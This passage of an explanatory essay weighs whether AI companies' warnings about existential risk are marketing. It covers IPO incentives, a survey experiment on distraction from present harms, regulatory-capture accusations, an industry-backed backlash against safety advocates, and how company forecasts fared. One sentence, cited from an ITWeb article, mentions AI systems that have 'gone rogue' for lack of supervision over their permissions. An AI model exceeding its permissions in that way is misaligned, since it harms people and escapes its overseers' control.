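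OpenAI may have given up more in September, when Altman said it would be inadvisable for the company to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* said OpenAI had been expected to raise $60 billion or more, but that it might have planned to wait anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, so AI companies could still sell shares despite the alarm.

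Observers disagree about what investors want to hear. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thought that attention to the danger was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the round of meetings at which a company promotes its shares. Technology Magazine's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Reverse Job Doom Narrative* reported that the two men had softened their predictions about unemployment in 2026, and attributed the change to the same share sales, because large investors like stability. If stronger and milder warnings both count as evidence of marketing, no warning could count against the theory. To make it testable, a critic would have to say in advance which kind of statement helps a company raise money.

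The companies' growth doesn't show whether the warnings help them, because sales also rise when a product is useful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting speed of development made more people worry. If fear were the best way to sell AI, Jensen Huang would have a strong reason to use it, since his company, Nvidia, supplies chips to much of the industry. But he told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

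Amodei responded to critics who wanted Anthropic to advertise AI's benefits instead. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), he wrote that most people now find promises to cure cancer deceptive, and that only curing it would win back their trust. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

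### Attention to present harms

An ITWeb article argued in October 2026 that a focus on superintelligence that may never arrive could distract people from surveillance, insecure products, the concentration of power and data centres' use of water and electricity. It also argued that when people say an AI system has "gone rogue", they overlook the responsibility of whoever gave it permissions and failed to supervise it.

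Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms, such as bias and misinformation.

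| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear |
| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact of those harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline |
| May | The same | Likelihood of those harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant |
| June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12, not significant |
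| June | The same | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11, not significant |
| June | The same | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07, not significant |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced the difference, after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. The headlines made people in the February and June experiments think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms.

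Only the May result for impact points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, so they were not preoccupied with extinction.

The study has several limits. The participants came from an online panel, balanced for gender and political views, and ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the New York Times. Reading five headlines once is very different from seeing years of news coverage. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there is none, though a study of 4,800 people would probably have detected a large one.

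People can worry about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its coverage in 2026, but it is hard to say whether the subjects it dropped lost attention overall.

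*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks down the charge that companies use existential risk to distract from present harms, and finds most of its steps doubtful. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. But it finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It also argues that OpenAI's restrictive agreements suggest that the company wants to limit discussion of all harms, which doesn't fit a strategy of using one kind of harm to hide another.

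Many experts are concerned about both kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Five risks remained above 10% even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These experts ranked power and inequality alongside weapons, whereas people who call the warnings a distraction treat these risks as rivals for attention.

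### Who gains from regulation

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. The charge rests on the fixed cost of complying with rules. If audits and legal work cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and half of revenue for one that brings in $40 million. The larger company can sincerely support a burdensome rule and still gain from it.

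Trent adds that a $100 million training run is a negligible expense for Anthropic but would bankrupt a start-up, and that New York's RAISE Act and similar bills use thresholds of that kind. This example partly undermines his case, because a start-up that can't afford such a run would be exempt. Most of the burden would fall on well-funded challengers just below the leaders.

Anthropic lobbies hard. According to Trent, it spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, backed Californian bills on auditors, and left a major trade group that it thought too soft on chip exports. It also asked for a regulator that could block or reverse a model's release. This record shows that Anthropic wants regulation and is willing to pay for influence, but whether its lobbying amounts to regulatory capture depends on what the rules do.

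Rules can help established companies by being too expensive for newcomers to follow or too weak to restrain anyone. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking expensive rules. The draft bill that leaked in October is better described as too weak, although Amodei's later principles are much stricter. Anthropic's critics could therefore be right that it writes laws to suit itself but wrong that it does so by making them expensive to follow.

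OpenAI's record does not fit Sacks' theory well either. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 but was opposing it by 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Companies that wanted costly rules to shut out competitors would have had good reason to support it.

A company that persuades a government its product is dangerous also can't control what the government does next. Trent reports that when export controls hit Anthropic's own models, LeCun said the fear-mongering had finally worked. He meant it as mockery, but it describes a real drawback for companies that issue such warnings.

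The campaign against AI regulation has commercial backers too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling these people a "doomer cult" or linking them to left-wing politics, and found that all nine surged right after Coxon resigned.

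Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and political groups working on the industry's behalf. The groups included Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which are affiliated with the industry, and Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this political work. President Trump called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax.

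Johnston chose accounts because they promoted these arguments, so his data can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. Accounts that all post more after a famous resignation may be coordinating, or they may be reacting to the same news. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to any AI company. Johnston also acknowledges that well-funded groups campaign on the other side.

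Andreessen Horowitz's opposition can also be interpreted in more than one way. It is evidence against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which "Big Tech" as a whole wants regulation. But an investor in start-ups would oppose stricter rules if they favoured the leading laboratories, as Sacks claims, and would also oppose sensible rules that reduced its profits. Both sides have a financial stake in the dispute, and we can't tell from their interests whether a particular rule would make AI safer.

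### Company forecasts and what happened

The criti-hype argument is strongest when a technology cannot do what its makers claim. If AI companies have been exaggerating, their forecasts should have run well ahead of events. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public had underestimated AI the most.

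Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about progress, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

Forecasters had done better with 2025 alone. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Outside experts had also been moving their dates earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future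 of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that in October 2023 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the previous year.

Individual company predictions have a more mixed record.

| Date | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it in a year | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added in May 2026 |
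| May 2025 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Smaller losses by 2026 than Altman had expected; the period runs until 2030 |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

Amodei's forecast about code was too fast. Fourteen months after he made it, his own company, Anthropic, had not reached the level he expected within six months, and most other companies presumably use AI less. But he was right about the direction, and a reader who believed the forecast but allowed an extra year would have been closer to the truth than one who dismissed it as salesmanship.

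Amodei's forecast about jobs looks worse so far. Altman, who had also expected more job losses, said in 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong". Amodei now argues that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time and make them far more productive. Employment depends on customers, managers and laws as well as on what a model can do, so the heads of AI companies have less of an advantage in predicting it.

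OpenAI's forecast of AI discoveries was too cautious. The Navier–Stokes problem concerns equations for the motion of fluids and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. The announcement of a result on it caused a dispute about credit, because two mathematicians who were close to a solution had been consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it had not knowingly used their work but could not rule out that their data had helped to improve the model. Even with some indirect help, the result was far more than a very small discovery, and it came more than a year before OpenAI expected significant ones.

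A fourth prediction can soon be checked. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its description, part of which appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, included matching the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates in most fields and working alone on complex tasks for "hours, days, or even weeks". The best models have arguably reached that standard in mathematics. They had not reached it in AI research by October, when two models fell far short of a human training method in Epoch AI's test.

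Todd's broader scoring should count for more than a handful of well-known predictions, which are not a fair sample. Accuracy is also less impressive from company leaders because they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their forecasts partly describe their own plans.

Even so, the record makes it hard to believe that companies exaggerated AI's power just to impress customers. Hype means claiming more than a product can do. If a company predicts what its models will soon be able to do, and the prediction is roughly right about both the abilities and the date, it was useful information, even if it also helped to sell shares. Senator Merkley's warning was misleading because the software did not work. A warning about AI that can break into computer systems is different once governments have watched AI do so in tests.

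Accurate forecasts of what AI can do do not show that the companies can control it, and they make a failure to prepare harder to excuse. OpenAI foresaw a model like Astra but did not publish a standard for its safeguards in time. Hubinger believes that Anthropic is trying its best, but he wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.
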